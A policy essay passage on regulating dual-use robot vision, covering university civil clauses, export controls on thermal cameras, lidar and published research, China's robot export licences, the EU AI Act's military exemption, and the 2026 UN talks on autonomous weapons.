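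Political support for civil clauses has weakened since Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine. In 2024 Bavaria banned its universities from having them, as part of a law to support the German armed forces. Opponents challenged the law in the state's constitutional court. Both sides can appeal to academic freedom, because a civil clause may prevent a researcher from accepting a defence project she believes in, while a ban on such clauses prevents a university from deciding what research to do. The European Commission and the German research ministry have also proposed closer links between civilian and military research, though neither proposal forbids a university to refuse such links.

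### Export law for cameras and for knowledge

Governments can punish people who break export rules, but not companies that break a pledge. The EU's dual-use regulation (2021/821) has an annex of items that exporters need an authorisation to send out of the EU. Most of the annex follows the Wassenaar Arrangement, under which 42 states coordinate their export control lists. For most items, a general authorisation covers exports to a few close partners, including the United States, Japan and the United Kingdom.

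The annex lists thermal cameras whose uncooled sensors detect infrared of 8 to 14 micrometres, which passes through smoke, but exempts those that take no more than nine pictures per second. The night-driving robot of Datar and colleagues travelled at 0.95 metres per second, so with an exempt camera it would move only about 11 centimetres between pictures. A vehicle travelling at 20 miles per hour would move about a metre. The limit therefore hampers fast vehicles and missiles far more than slow ground robots, whether they belong to a fire brigade or an army. American rules use the same limit but still apply lighter controls to cameras below it.

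Another exemption applies to certain cameras with a fixed lens and no built-in display, if each pixel covers an angle of at least 2 milliradians. A person half a metre wide at 100 metres spans 5 milliradians, or at most two and a half pixels in such a camera. This limit does separate safety uses from military ones, because the camera could warn a driver about a nearby pedestrian but would be nearly useless for spotting a distant soldier.

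Most other robot sensors are easier to export. The annex covers lidar made for space or for mapping shallow seabeds from the air, and lidar that uses coherent detection and resolves angles finer than 20 microradians. A typical robot's lidar resolves a few milliradians, about a hundred times coarser. Most ordinary colour cameras are also uncontrolled. Export law thus restricts the good passive night sensors that a scout needs to stay hidden more than it restricts the active sensors that would reveal it.

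The EU's export controls are much looser for knowledge. They don't apply to technology or software "in the public domain", meaning available without restrictions on further dissemination. They also exempt basic scientific research, which the regulation defines as work not mainly directed at a specific practical aim. A project to find people in smoke has an obvious practical aim, so it may not qualify. However, the public-domain exemption applies once the paper, code and weights are online for everyone.

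The US Export Administration Regulations likewise exclude published information. Their exemption for fundamental research is broader than the EU's because it covers science and engineering whose results researchers ordinarily publish, even if the work has a practical goal. Researchers lose the exemption if they accept limits on publication for proprietary or national security reasons, but regain it when the limits are lifted. A university team funded by the Army can therefore discuss its results with a Chinese colleague, as long as the Army has no power to keep them secret.

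Export law can tightly control unpublished knowledge about sensors. In 2007 the American company ITT pleaded guilty to sending technical data about military night-vision equipment abroad, including to China, and agreed to pay $100 million. The case came under the stricter law on military items. It shows that export law can cover drawings as well as devices, so the exemption for published work is a deliberate choice.

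The exemption can favour open publication over controlled access, which is the more cautious kind of release. If a university gives a model only to approved users and forbids them to share it, the model is no longer available without restrictions. The university might then need an authorisation to send it to a fire service in Brazil if it falls within a listed category, but would not need one to publish it openly. Most vision models for finding people or judging terrain are probably not listed, so the problem is rare for now, but it could become more common if governments list more software.

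The EU regulation also requires an exporter to get authorisation for an unlisted item if the exporter knows, or is told by the authorities, that the item is for certain military uses in a country under an arms embargo. A company can ask a named customer about the intended use, but a researcher who uploads a file has no customer to ask.

Martina reports that a former American defence technology official and three researchers told Reuters that the Chinese company Unitree had based its most successful robot dogs on breakthroughs in walking funded by the Army Research Laboratory and other US military programmes. If Unitree learned about these breakthroughs from published papers, nobody needed an export licence. The PLA has since appeared with an armed Unitree robot, but the company's low prices have also given other customers, including rescue researchers, a robot they could afford.

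From 29 December 2026, China will also require export licences for legged and wheeled robots above weight limits of 65 to 80 kilograms, for some robot joints and for a range of software, according to Modern Robotics & A.I.'s *China to require export licences for big legged robots* (2026). The Chinese government describes the items as dual-use and cites national security. Small robots like the Go2, which weighs about 15 kilograms, fall below the limits but could still carry a camera into a building.

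China's export rules cover software more broadly than robots. Radar Digital's *China restricts exports of robots and robotics software* (2026) reports that they include operating systems, simulators and AI training technology, even for humanoid robots too light to need a licence themselves. If officials apply the rules to code that anyone can already download, Chinese researchers could find it harder to share their work than European or American researchers.

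It is too early to measure any effect of the export controls on armies, but Unitree's shares fell immediately, as Stan (2026) reports in *China robot export controls reach legged robots, joints and AI tools*. The fall suggests that investors expect Unitree to lose sales, most of them presumably to civilians. Foreign armies with money can buy from other manufacturers, but a rescue laboratory on a small budget may not find another robot at the same price.

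### The military exemption in the EU AI Act

Export law governs where an item goes, while the EU's AI Act (Regulation 2024/1689) sets conditions for selling and using AI within the EU, with stricter duties for riskier uses. Article 2(3) exempts systems sold or used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes. The exemption applies to private companies as well as armies.

The word "exclusively" matters for dual-use vision. If a company sells the same drone system to soldiers and first responders, the Act covers the system. The Dutch swarm project that Longo studied might eventually lead to such a product. If an army lends a military robot to a fire service, the Act covers the fire service's use but not the army's. The Act can therefore make a shared product safer before it goes on sale, but it can't prevent an army from using a civilian detector to choose targets.

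The Act also exempts systems developed and put into service solely for scientific research. It exempts systems released under free and open-source licences too, unless their use is high-risk or falls under the Act's bans or transparency rules. A university could publish its smoke detector with few obligations, but a company that built it into a safety product might have many more.

The EU AI Act addresses surveillance more than war. It bans police from identifying people in public places in real time by their faces or other bodily features, with exceptions for terrorist threats, suspects in serious crimes and searches for victims or missing people. The ban doesn't cover a detector that finds people without identifying them. Systems that monitor workers' behaviour and performance will have to meet the duties for high-risk AI.

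EU legislators explain in the Act's preamble that defence policy belongs largely to the member states, and that international law is the more suitable framework for AI in the use of lethal force. That leaves the regulation of such uses to international negotiations, where the countries with the most advanced weapons can block an agreement.

### The UN talks on autonomous weapons

Countries have discussed autonomous weapons since 2014 under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty that 128 states have joined. Each of its five protocols sets rules for a particular kind of weapon. Its members decide by consensus, so any one of them can block a decision.

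In 2023 states asked a group of government experts to draft the elements of a possible agreement, without deciding whether it would be binding. The group's *Rolling text* (GGE on LAWS, 2025) characterises a lethal autonomous weapon system as a combination of weapons and other components that can "identify, select, and engage a target" without intervention. This describes a whole weapon, so a network that recognises mud or finds people in smoke wouldn't count, and neither would a scout that only reports what it sees. DARPA's four vehicles in Kentucky could probably be excluded too, because an operator decided whether to attack.

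In September 2025, 42 countries called the draft a sufficient basis for negotiations, and a year later more than 70 did, according to Automated Decision Research's *Over 70 states now support elements work at CCW GGE* (2026). In a United Nations transcript, the experts' chair told a preparatory meeting that they had adopted their final report by consensus on 4 September 2026. Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama then proposed 25 days of negotiations in 2027 on a new protocol (Løvold, *Cross-regional group of seven moves to launch AI weapons treaty talks*, 2026).

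The review conference that had to decide on the proposal met in Geneva from 16 to 21 November 2026 and ended without a mandate to negotiate a treaty. The countries instead agreed that the experts should "elaborate" an instrument during 2027 and 2028, and postponed deciding whether it will be binding, according to Jurist's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026).

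*Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026) describes how the wording changed several times during the last night. A planned protocol became an instrument with binding and non-binding elements. At about two in the morning, delegates considered a text to "negotiate" an instrument that would include prohibitions and restrictions. Russia reportedly objected to those words, and they were gone by half past three. Løvold writes for the advocacy group Lex International, which wants a binding treaty, and much of his account comes from closed meetings, but his account of the final decision matches other reports.

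Jurist reports that Russia argued existing humanitarian law already covers autonomous weapons, while the United States preferred voluntary standards to immediate prohibitions. Most participating governments disagreed, arguing that the people who wrote the laws of war did not have automated targeting in mind. Stop Killer Robots, a coalition that campaigns for a treaty, counted 98 states that supported a binding agreement or were open to negotiating one.

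Switzerland, whose ambassador presided, called the result a "significant step forward", while the International Committee of the Red Cross regretted the lack of a clear mandate to negotiate. Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, described it as a glass half full or half empty, according to ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026). The experts have a deadline and a more definite task than before, but a country that refused to accept the word "negotiate" in 2026 will still be able to refuse a binding text in 2028.

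An earlier protocol to the same convention suggests that a treaty could ban a weapon without banning the technology behind it. In 1995 the members agreed to ban laser weapons specifically designed to blind people permanently. They did not ban lasers, so armies still use laser rangefinders and robots still use lidar. Armies have not fielded blinding lasers in large numbers since, but few had done so before, and most generals may not have wanted them much. Autonomous weapons already appeal to armies more than blinding lasers did.

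Supporters of a treaty could also negotiate outside the convention, without the countries that object. Opponents of landmines did this in the 1990s, and most countries joined the resulting 1997 treaty. The United States, Russia and China never joined, and in 2025 Finland, Poland and the three Baltic states decided to withdraw because they feared a Russian attack. A treaty on autonomous weapons could face the same problem, since the countries most likely to need such weapons for defence would be the first to regret signing.
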